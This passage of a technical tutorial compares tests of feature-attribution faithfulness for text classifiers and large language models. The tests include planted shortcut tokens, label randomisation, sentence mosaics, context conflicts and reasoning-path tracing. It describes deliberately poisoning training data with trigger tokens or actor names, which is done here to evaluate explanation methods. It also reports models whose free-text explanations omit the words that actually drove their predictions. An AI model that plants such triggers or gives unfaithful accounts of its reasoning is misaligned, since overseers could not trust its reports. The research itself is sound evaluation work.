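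Model C shows why the definition needs both agreement and validity. Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.5, which exactly predicts the effect of masking that word, so agreement is perfect. Validity fails, however, because the model was never trained on text that begins with a mask. Gradients often have the opposite problem. Even if a model was trained on masked text, they may predict the effect of a mask badly because they describe the effect of a tiny change.

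Taken literally, however, the validity condition is too broad. Hsia and colleagues' wrapped system would meet it, because the wrapper's detector was trained on exactly the reduced texts that the test uses. What the model learned to do with those texts also matters. Masked fine-tuning trains it to give the correct label from the remaining words, whereas the detector was trained to recognise the test's inputs.

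Guide Labs has an interest in this definition because it built a language model to satisfy it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the model, Steerling-8B, which was trained to fill in masked tokens, with a different share of the text masked each time. Masked text is therefore a normal input, and the evaluator can test the released model itself rather than a copy. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

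Few evaluators can choose how their model was pretrained, but they can favour edits that leave ordinary text. Deleting "not" from "not good film" leaves "good film", a phrase that reviewers write, so a change in the classifier's prediction is much easier to interpret than one caused by a row of mask tokens.

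## Planted shortcuts: checking against evidence known to matter

Deletion tests use the model's response to altered text to estimate which words matter, so strange text can distort the result. An evaluator can avoid this by training a model that has to rely on certain words, then checking whether an attribution method ranks those words first in a complete text. XAI-Units did this with handcrafted networks and a trigger word. Bastings and colleagues developed a version for classifiers trained on real datasets.

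Researchers plant shortcuts to find out which explanation methods would help a developer discover real ones. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the labels in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews can learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text.

### The protocol

1. Choose a type of shortcut that the attribution method ought to find.
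2. Insert it into copies of real training texts and set each copy's label to match the shortcut. Also make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the original data plus the altered copies, and a second model on the original data alone.
4. Verify that the first model relies on the shortcut.
5. Score the tokens of the test texts with each attribution method.
6. Measure how highly each method ranks the shortcut tokens.

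Bastings and colleagues built their shortcuts from invented tokens that never occur in the original data. If we call these tokens "zig", "zag" and "zog", the three types are:

- **Single token:** "zig" means negative and "zag" means positive.
- **Token in context:** "zig" and "zag" have these meanings only if "zog" is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** "zig" before "zag" means negative, and "zag" before "zig" means positive.

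The last two types resemble "3 out of 10", where "3" means little by itself. For these, Bastings and colleagues also put one of the tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the label, so the model could not learn to rely on that token alone. The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger.

### How to verify that the model uses the shortcut

In the altered test set, a random choice determines both the shortcut and the label. The review "not good film" might receive "zag" and "zig", in that order, and the label "positive". The original words therefore don't predict the label, and a model that ignores the planted tokens should be right half the time. The models trained on the original data scored exactly 50%, while those trained with shortcuts scored at least 99.7%, which they could not have done without using the planted tokens. On ordinary test texts, the models trained with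 shortcuts lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average.

There can still be a problem even when accuracy without the cue is 50%. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, planted a decisive example in each prompt. In one task, most examples fit two rules. For instance, "aaba → b" could mean "give the third letter" or "give the letter that differs". Only one example in the prompt showed which rule was right.

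Without the decisive example, the model Gemma-2-2B answered 98.0% of questions correctly when the first rule was right and 0.5% when the second was. It was using the first rule by default rather than guessing, even though its average accuracy was close to 50%. It therefore didn't need the decisive example in about half of the prompts. The test assumed that this example always mattered, and that assumption may be the main reason leave-one-out ranked it first in only 56% of cases.

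A sentiment model could have a similar fallback, because the original review's sentiment sometimes matches the planted label. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

### Precision at k and mean rank

Two measures summarise how well a method finds the planted tokens. If a text contains k of them:

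precision at k = (number of planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

rank = position of the lowest-ranked planted token

The evaluator averages both over all the test texts. The best possible precision is 1, and the best possible rank is k.

Suppose Model D has learned the ordered pair. If both planted tokens are present, it gives a probability of 1 to the class that their order indicates. Otherwise it behaves like Model A. It therefore classifies "zag not good zig film" as positive with s = 1. Deleting either planted token lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.1, the value Model A gives.

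| Explanation | zag | not | good | zig | film | Precision at 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0.325 | −0.242 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A poor explanation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Random scores (average) | | | | | | 0.4 | 4 |

Leave-one-out and Shapley values still give "good" different scores, but both rank the planted tokens first. The evaluator can therefore test both methods without deciding which definition of importance is right. The poor explanation ranks one planted token first and the other no higher than random scores would on average, so it helps to report both measures.

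### Results for BERT and LSTM models

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network that reads text one token at a time. They used SST2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They tried three shortcuts per dataset, giving nine settings for each type of model. The table shows the precision on IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long as SST2 sentences.

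| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
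| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Random scores had a precision of 0.01 or less on the LSTM.

For BERT, the gradient norm had a precision between 0.87 and 1.00 in all nine settings. For the LSTM, its precision was about 0.5 in the six settings with two-token shortcuts, as would be expected if it usually found one token and missed the other. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 on one of the two-token shortcuts, so a developer who tested it only on single-token shortcuts would have badly overestimated it.

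The first two rows of the table use the same gradients, but one scores each token by the length of its gradient and the other by the mean of the gradient's components. A gradient with two components, 3 and −3, has a length of about 4.2 but a mean of 0. For BERT, using the mean instead of the length lowered precision from about 0.99 to about 0.4 in most settings. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had earlier found planted single tokens in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time, and Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to their use of the mean.

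Other settings also affect precision. On SST2 with a single-token shortcut, integrated gradients for BERT had a precision of 0.29 with a reference of zeros and 0.71 with mask tokens. Explaining probabilities instead of logits lowered the precision with mask tokens to 0.48. Averaging over 1,000 points rather than 100 made little difference. But increasing LIME's altered copies from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision on the toxic comments from 0.67 to 0.98.

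Precision also doesn't measure how far down the ranking a missed token falls. LIME had a fairly high precision of 0.77 for BERT on the IMDB context shortcut, but its mean rank was 97. The gradient norm's mean rank was 2, the best possible.

A developer should therefore test the exact configuration users will see, on the same type of model, with shortcuts at least as complex as those that would cause concern. Even then, as with recursive ROAR, the result can justify choosing a method for similar models but doesn't validate the heat-maps of an existing classifier.

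### Randomising the labels

Adding a cue that always matches the label doesn't guarantee a model will use it, because the rest of the text may predict the label just as well. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this fault in an earlier test that paired pictures of dogs and birds with matching backgrounds. The test depended on the classifier using the background, but a model trained on those pictures could reach high accuracy from the animals alone.

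They first weaken the original evidence by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. In a task with two classes, a model that ignores the planted cue can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, this limit is 50%. On 1,000 test texts, guessing would reach 55% accuracy less than once in 1,000 attempts, so a model with accuracy above 95% must be using the cue. The altered copies in Bastings and colleagues' protocol have the same property, but the original texts keep their real labels.

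Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with attention learned to classify the reviews with more than 97% accuracy. Articles were the only words that predicted the label, but they received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. One possible reason is that a recurrent network's vector for each word also contains information about neighbouring words, so the model can get information about an article by attending to a word near it.

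They then made a harder version in which only the articles in the first half of a review matched the label. A randomly chosen article was used throughout the second half. In one training run, the network put all its attention on the informative articles, but over 11 runs these articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. A single run could have made attention look like an excellent explanation. The results of Bastings and colleagues also come from a single run, so small differences between methods in their table may not be reliable.

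Zhou and colleagues also tested models that select a few words as a rationale and classify the review from those words alone. With the simpler cue, nearly all these models selected the articles almost perfectly. In the harder version, some left out informative articles and included irrelevant ones. A rationale can therefore contain every word the classifier received and still mislead people about which ones it used.

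### What highlighting can't show

A method can score perfectly on the ordered pair without showing that order matters. In the toy example, leave-one-out gives "zag" and "zig" 0.9 each, as it would for any ordered pair that overturned a 0.9 verdict. A developer who saw these scores might reasonably conclude that each word is a sign of a positive review. To discover the rule, the developer would have to swap the words and see the prediction change. Bastings and colleagues accept that token scores do not reveal the model's logic or interactions between words.

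Highlighting has even more trouble with absent words. If a model learns that reviews without "zag" are negative, there is nothing in a negative review to highlight. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with photographs, attribution methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar gap for internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. It compared pairs of slightly different texts and measured how well attributions picked out the features affected by the change, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attributions scored 0.792 when the change inserted a sentiment signal and 0.520 when it deleted one.

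### Using ordinary sentences instead of invented tokens

Invented tokens may be easier to find than natural evidence because they are unlike the surrounding text. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) avoids them by joining ordinary sentences into a "mosaic". Half the sentences belong to the class the method has to explain, and the rest to other classes. Positive attribution scores should fall in the first group and negative scores in the second. The TextFocus score is the share of total attribution that falls where it should, with each score counted as an absolute value and divided by the length of its sentence.

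For example, suppose a mosaic contains two sentences of two words each. The words in the target sentence score 0.6 and −0.2, and those in the other sentence score 0.1 and −0.3. The correctly placed scores are the positive one in the target sentence and the negative one in the other. Ignoring signs and dividing by sentence length, these two scores become 0.3 and 0.15, and all four add up to 0.6. The TextFocus score is therefore 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, while random scores would get about 0.5.

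Mariotti and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews and on tweets labelled by emotion.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The plain gradient's failure on TextFocus is consistent with its success on BERT in the shortcut tests, because the two results come from different versions of the gradient. TextFocus needs signed scores, so Mariotti and colleagues used the mean of the gradient, which also did badly in the shortcut tests. The gradient norm, which did well in those tests, has no signs, so it can't do well on TextFocus.

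When Mariotti and colleagues replaced the trained model with a random one, the average score for integrated gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51, as it should. The test still assumes that a sentence's label shows where the model found its evidence. Using only sentences that the model classifies correctly makes this assumption more likely to hold, but a positive review can contain criticism that the model rightly counts as negative. Mosaics are also unusual inputs for a classifier trained on single reviews. Mariotti and colleagues found that a sentence's position in a mosaic had little effect on the ranking of its words, but this doesn't show that the model treats the sentence as it would on its own.

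### More realistic cues and newer models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, considered earlier planted shortcuts extreme and used actors' names instead. In their version of the IMDB reviews, one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. When the planted names occurred in about 0.3% of the training data, GPT-2's accuracy on positive reviews was 84.1% with the original names but 54.3% with the name of the actor from the negative reviews. When they occurred in 1%, GPT-2 misclassified every review that contained the actor associated with the opposite class. Even at a frequency of 0.1%, a name that matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

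To test the attribution methods, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and compared the score each method gave the "bad" actor's name with the score it gave a random name in the same place. This is a stricter test than ranking an invented token, because a method that highlights all names gets no credit. LIME separated the two groups of names better than integrated gradients. A new method from Eshuijs and colleagues, which traces the influence of selected attention heads back to the tokens, did at least as well as LIME with one run of the model instead of 3,000. But they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same planted names, so the result needs to be confirmed on other kinds of shortcut.

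Ye and colleagues used the prompts with one decisive example to extend the idea to models of up to 27 billion parameters from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, released in 2023 and 2024. They found that the gradient norm often beat integrated gradients, as it had on BERT. They suggest that a point halfway between a reference of zeros and a prompt may not represent the same task, so gradients there may be irrelevant. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on the larger models. Success on a small model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a large one, even within the same family.

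### When the evaluator doesn't know the cue

In all these tests, the evaluator knows what to look for, but a developer checking a real model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-ray images and photographs of dogs. They trained models to rely on a visual cue (a small text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background). They called a model flawed only if adding the cue switched more than 85% of its other predictions to the associated class, and sound only if every cue did so less than 10% of the time.

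They then compared each heat-map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the visual similarity, where 1 means identical.

| Method | X-rays of hands, flawed model | X-rays of hands, sound model | Dogs, flawed model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
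| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag in flawed models, but they often highlighted it in sound models too. For the dog photographs, the gradient map was closer to the ideal for the model that ignored the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

This suggests an extra control for text. The protocol of Bastings and colleagues already includes a model trained without the shortcut. An evaluator can insert the planted tokens into that model's inputs, confirm that they barely change its output, and compute the attributions. If the planted tokens still rank first, the attribution method may be picking out unusual tokens rather than tokens the model uses.

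Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment. Without explanations, the median rating for the flawed model was 4. With SmoothGrad heat-maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible cues. The maps therefore made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Participants rejected it, with a median rating of 2, only when they had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures a model's response to concepts chosen by the user.

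*Post hoc Explanations* concerns images, and its conclusion is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare all types of explainer in that setting. For text, however, rare cues create a simple practical problem. If a cue occurs in 0.3% of reviews, a developer who reads 100 randomly chosen heat-maps has only a 26% chance of seeing it even once:

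1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

A 95% chance would take about 1,000 heat-maps, and the developer would still have to recognise the cue as a problem.

An automated search can cover far more text. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model suggest suspicious patterns in training data and write each one as a short program that checks whether a text contains it. They kept the patterns that were associated with a label, then removed each pattern from real examples while trying to preserve the meaning, and measured the change in the classifier's output. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same task as e-SNLI, this test confirmed that BERT used nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used a pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it was strongly associated with contradiction in the data.

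The search misses shortcuts that a short program can't express, such as a vague difference in style. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits by hand and found that 94 preserved the correct label. When an edit confirms that a model relies on a particular word, a developer can test heat-maps against that word without planting a shortcut. For example, if removing a negation makes BERT much less confident that two sentences contradict each other, the attribution method should give that negation a high score.

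## Running the tests on large language models

A classifier gives the evaluator one obvious number to explain, the probability of the class it chose. A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, the probability of the answer is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

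The trigger-word Llama model in the software tests replied with a single character, so only one factor mattered. With a longer answer, the evaluator has to choose which factors to explain and which tokens can receive credit for them.

### One token, a sentence or the whole answer

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, illustrates the choice with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The evaluator could ask three different questions:

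| Question | Score to explain | Tokens that can receive credit |
|---|---|---|
| Why did "noir" come next? | log-probability of "noir" | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt tokens led to "noir", given the words before it? | log-probability of "noir" | the prompt only |
| Which prompt tokens led to the whole translation? | sum of the log-probabilities of all its tokens | the prompt only |

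For the first question, "Le chien est" rightly gets high scores because those words help predict the next one. For the second, those words stay in the input but receive no score, and "black" gets most of the credit. When explaining one sentence of a long answer, the sum covers only that sentence's tokens.

Developers can easily compute scores for the first question and mistake them for an answer to the second. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. When he ran integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, for 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. If a developer finds a false statement in a summary and the highest scores fall on the summary's preceding words, the developer might conclude that the source document played no part, even though a prompt-only explanation could trace the statement to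 one misleading sentence in that document.

Large models also complicate the software check that integrated gradients add up to the change in output. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. As the input moves from the reference to the real text, the model may switch sub-networks, making the output jump in ways the gradients miss. Nguyen found large gaps between the sum and the change in output for this reason, and they shrank substantially when he kept the choice of sub-networks fixed. Such a model may therefore fail the check even when the code is correct.

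### Rescoring the old answer or generating a new one

After deleting part of the prompt, an evaluator can rescore the original answer, measuring how probable it still is, or let the model write a new answer and compare it with the original. Nguyen's rule is to rescore, because a new answer responds to a different question. Rescoring also avoids the randomness of generation. But the model still predicts each word from the earlier words of the original answer, which can hide the effect of the deletion. If an answer mentions Paris twice, deleting the sentence about Paris from the prompt may make the first mention improbable, while the second remains easy to predict from the first.

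A new answer shows what a user would have received, but it may express the same content in other words, so the evaluator needs a measure of similarity. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, from August 2026, compares three measures on short biographies that models wrote from a list of facts. Two use new answers. Entailment uses a second model to judge whether the new text implies the target sentence, and cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the sentences. The third measure rescores the original sentence by its log-likelihood.

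For each measure, the table shows how much better Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preserved the target sentence when it saw only the selected facts than when it saw only the others. Higher values are better.

| Explanation | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, using new answers | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Trained surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
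| Llama's own ratings of the facts | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching picks the facts that share wording with the target sentence. Like the word-list program, it never runs the model. It still comes first by a wide margin on log-likelihood, but it falls behind LIME and the surrogate on entailment. It does well partly because the model was instructed to use only the listed facts, so shared wording indicates the source.

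The gap also depends on how many facts an explanation selects. Selecting all of them would give a log-likelihood gap of 1, the largest possible, because the model would get either the full prompt or nothing. The random selections were deliberately sparse, which may account for some of their negative results. A fairer control would randomly select the same number of facts as the explanation.

### Which unit to remove, and what it costs

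In a long prompt, redundancy often hides the effect of deleting a single token. Deleting a whole sentence removes more information and usually leaves readable text, but it does not show which word in the sentence mattered.

Suppose the prompt has 400 tokens in 20 sentences and the answer has 100 tokens. If the answer stays fixed, one run of the model gives the log-probabilities of all 100 tokens at once. The number of runs is then:

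| Task | Runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out by sentence | 21 |
| Leave-one-out by token | 401 |
| LIME with 1,000 altered prompts | 1,000 |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency at five sizes, one method | 10 |
| The same for ten random rankings | 100 |
| Soft perturbation (explained below), one answer token | 570 |
| Soft perturbation, every fifth answer token | up to 11,400 |

A compromise is to score the sentences first and then only the tokens in the three highest-scoring sentences, which takes 1 + 20 + 60 = 81 runs. This can miss a sentence that matters only in combination with another. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, extends LIME and SHAP to score parts of a context in such tasks.

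Generating new answers takes much more computation. Leave-one-out by sentence, with three new answers per prompt to average out randomness, takes 63 answers, or about 6,300 tokens that the model has to produce one after another.

The trained surrogate in the sentence-level study needs queries to the target model only during training. This small network learns from 20,000 queries which prompt sentences and answer sentences go together, then explains new answers without running the target again. If LIME uses 1,000 queries per prompt, it reaches the same total after 20 prompts. But the surrogate has learned which sentences usually go together, and that may not reflect what happened in a particular answer. Developers also have to train a new surrogate for each model and type of task.

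### What an outsider can test

Users can reach many commercial models only through an API, a service that returns text and sometimes probabilities. This limits which attribution methods they can use and which tests they can run.

| Access | Attribution methods | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Leave-one-out or LIME with new answers, trained surrogates | Deletion with new answers, prompts that contradict the model's memory |
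| Probabilities | Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values on the fixed answer | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, infidelity |
| Weights | Gradient methods, attention | Randomised weights, soft perturbation |
| Permission to train | – | Shuffled labels, retraining, masked training, planted shortcuts |

Each level includes the ones above it. "Probabilities" here means the probabilities of a text the evaluator supplies. If an API reports them only for text the model has just written, the evaluator can't use it to rescore an old answer after changing the prompt.

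Outsiders can't run the randomisation tests on a closed model or check whether masked prompts resemble its training data. They can still test whether removing a sentence changes the answer, which is enough to refute many explanations. They depend on the provider for the other tests.

### Soft perturbation

Soft perturbation is the name for deletion tests that remove text at random, with probabilities set by the scores. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted two such measures, which Zhao and Aletras had proposed for classifiers in 2023, to generated text. The scores must lie between 0 and 1:

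1. To test sufficiency, keep each component of token i's embedding with probability sᵢ and set it to zero otherwise.
2. To test comprehensiveness, keep each component with probability 1 − sᵢ.
3. Run the model and compare its probabilities for the next token with the original ones.

Zhao and Shan found that the probability of one particular token tended to collapse under almost any perturbation, so it hardly separated the methods. They therefore compare the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, using the Hellinger distance:

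H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pᵥ − √qᵥ)² )

The sum runs over every token v. The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. If H₀ is the distance when all the embeddings are zero, then:

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H after keeping) / H₀

Soft-NC = H after removing / H₀

NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. High values are good for both. For longer answers, Zhao and Shan compute the scores at every fifth token to save time.

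They used these measures to evaluate their own attribution method, ReAGent. It repeatedly replaces random tokens with a second model's guesses and adjusts the attribution scores according to how far the target token's probability falls. They tested eight methods on six older models, and only ReAGent consistently beat random scores. ReAGent needs only the model's probabilities, but the evaluation also needs its embeddings, so a user could run ReAGent on a closed model but be unable to repeat the evaluation there.

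The toy classifier shows how removing unequal amounts of text distorts these measures. Leave-one-out gives the words of "not good film" the scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0 for Model A. If we keep each word with probability equal to its score, we keep 1.1 words on average, and the model's average probability of "negative" is 0.628. An explanation that scores every word 0.9 contains no information, but it looks more sufficient because it removes less text. It keeps 2.7 words on average, and the average probability is 0.797, which is closer to the 0.9 for the full text.

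To equalise the amounts, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, published in January 2026, raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. In the toy example, leave-one-out keeps 1.1/3 = 0.367 of the words. With α at about 9.5, the uninformative scores fall from 0.9 to 0.367 each, and the average probability of "negative" drops to 0.484, well below 0.628. The evaluator repeats this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and reports the area under the resulting curve. Each of the two measures therefore takes 285 runs, which gives the 570 in the table above.

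A score of exactly 0 stays 0 when raised to any positive power, so the leave-one-out scores for the toy review can't reach a π above two thirds, however small α is.

For Llama on film reviews, the original measures compared methods that kept very different amounts of text. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the plain gradient kept 18 to 21, so random scores got a better Soft-NS (0.132) than any of those three (at most 0.089). After the correction, random scores had the lowest sufficiency on these reviews for both Llama and Mistral.

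In the corrected results, no attribution method dominated on sufficiency, and most beat random scores only when the model kept more than half of the text (π above 0.5). For each model, at least two methods had worse average comprehensiveness than random scores. ReAGent was one of them for one model, though it ran with far fewer steps than Zhao and Shan had used, to limit computation.

Grad-ELLM, a new method which the same study proposes, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. Its lead on one of them depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, where the values are several times larger than elsewhere. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550 on that model, behind attention at 0.567 and another method, value zeroing, at 0.568. The correction also doesn't make zeroed embeddings any more like the inputs the model was trained on.

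### When the source of the answer is known

An evaluator can find out where a model's answer came from, without altering the prompt afterwards, by giving the model a passage that contradicts what it has memorised. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. For example, a model that has memorised that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport is given a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so an accurate explanation should highlight it. This works like a planted shortcut but requires no training.

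They built four kinds of prompt:

- one passage that contradicts the model's memory
- one irrelevant passage with a tempting wrong answer, such as a wrestling company based in Santiago
- two passages that contradict the model's memory and each other
- one irrelevant passage and one that contradicts the model's memory

Sun and colleagues tested four methods on five models of up to 7 billion parameters. Feature ablation is leave-one-out with a padding token as the replacement. Their own method, MechLight, finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer and uses that head's attention weights as token scores.

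The first two columns of the table show how much of the uncertainty about the answer's source disappears once you know the five highest scores in each passage. The last two give the typical value of 1/rank for the answer token, so 0.5 corresponds to second place.

| Method | Memory or passage? | Which of two passages? | Answer token, one passage | Answer token, two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
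| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | very variable |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | low | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Attention | about 9% | low | 0.147 | 0.162 |

MechLight did best overall. Feature ablation was second best at identifying the source, but its results varied greatly between models and datasets. Integrated gradients often ranked the answer token fairly high, but their scores barely indicated whether the model had used the passage. Even the best method removed only about a quarter of the uncertainty.

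All the methods got worse as the passages became longer. On the longest, they often failed to rank the answer token among the top ten. With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later one, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. This pattern held when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so the content did not cause it. The models themselves may respond more strongly to some positions, but the methods favoured opposite positions on the same models, so at least some of the bias probably comes from the methods.

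MechLight leads, but it requires the rival answer, which a user outside the experiment would rarely know. It also chooses its attention head by one rule when the answer came from the passage and by another when it came from memory. Because the evaluation measures how well the scores distinguish these two cases, some of MechLight's success may come from the choice of head. Integrated gradients might also have done better with more steps, since it used only 10, half the usual minimum.

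Sun and colleagues also examined failures, where none of the five highest-scoring tokens was the answer the model had copied. In some, the scores concentrated on words in the question, such as "In what country". The model needs the question to know which fact to copy, so these scores aren't necessarily wrong. The test is more reliable for judging the choice between passages than the ranking of every token. It covers only the first token of short answers.

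### Following influence through the model's own text

When a model reasons step by step, a prompt sentence can affect the final answer through an intermediate step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes a method called CAGE to trace these indirect effects. CAGE uses any ordinary attribution method to score how much all earlier text, including the model's own, influences each generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.

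Suppose the prompt says "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 5." The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". Invented direct scores might be:

| Generated sentence | "3 boxes of 4 pens" | "gives away 5" | "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| 12 − 5 = 7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The direct scores for the answer make the second prompt sentence look three times as important as the first. CAGE passes the 0.6 for the intermediate step back to the prompt:

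"3 boxes of 4 pens": 0.1 + 0.6 · 0.9 = 0.64

"gives away 5": 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.36

For longer texts, if the matrix A holds all the direct scores, the total influence along every path is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the direct scores from five attribution methods, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The deletion tests removed whole sentences from the prompt and rescored the original output. CAGE outperformed the direct scores in all 40 comparisons on long questions and lists of facts, by an average of 11%, and in all 40 on mathematics problems, by an average of 16%.

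These wins show that CAGE usually orders the prompt sentences better for deletion than the direct scores do. The 80 comparisons are not independent, because two similar measures evaluate the same explanations. Some margins are also tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. Walker and Ewetz didn't compare CAGE with surrogate methods such as the one in the sentence-level study.

These deletion tests don't check the path through the intermediate steps, which is the new part of the explanation. An evaluator could check it by changing "12" to "15" in the model's first step and seeing whether the answer becomes 10. If the evaluator leaves the reasoning in place and rescores only the final answer, deleting "3 boxes of 4 pens" can affect the answer only directly, because the first step still contains "12".

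In another test, Walker and Ewetz inserted distractors into mathematics problems and measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 cases, but its best result was only 0.635 out of 1. The distractors all read "Unrelated sentence.", so they should have been easy to recognise.

CAGE also assumes that influence adds up along paths and is never negative, so it doesn't give a negative score to a prompt sentence that is evidence against the answer. The method doesn't work if a provider hides the intermediate text.

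### When the model explains itself

Users can also ask a model why it gave an answer. Unlike a list of token scores, the reply can mention reasons that appear nowhere in the input. If the model instead rates the parts of its prompt, an evaluator can test the ratings like any other scores. In the sentence-level study, Llama's ratings of its own prompts did poorly on all three measures, but Gemma-2-9B's ratings had the highest entailment gap of any black-box method on that model, 0.289.

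Explanations written as free text need other tests. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words that changed a model's prediction and checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. In one example, the model was asked how "A tall person in a suit" relates to a description of a man in a black suit. When they changed "suit" to "blue suit", the prediction changed from "neutral" to "contradiction", but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person". With one model and dataset, they found insertions for 59% of the test cases that changed the prediction but didn't appear in the explanation.

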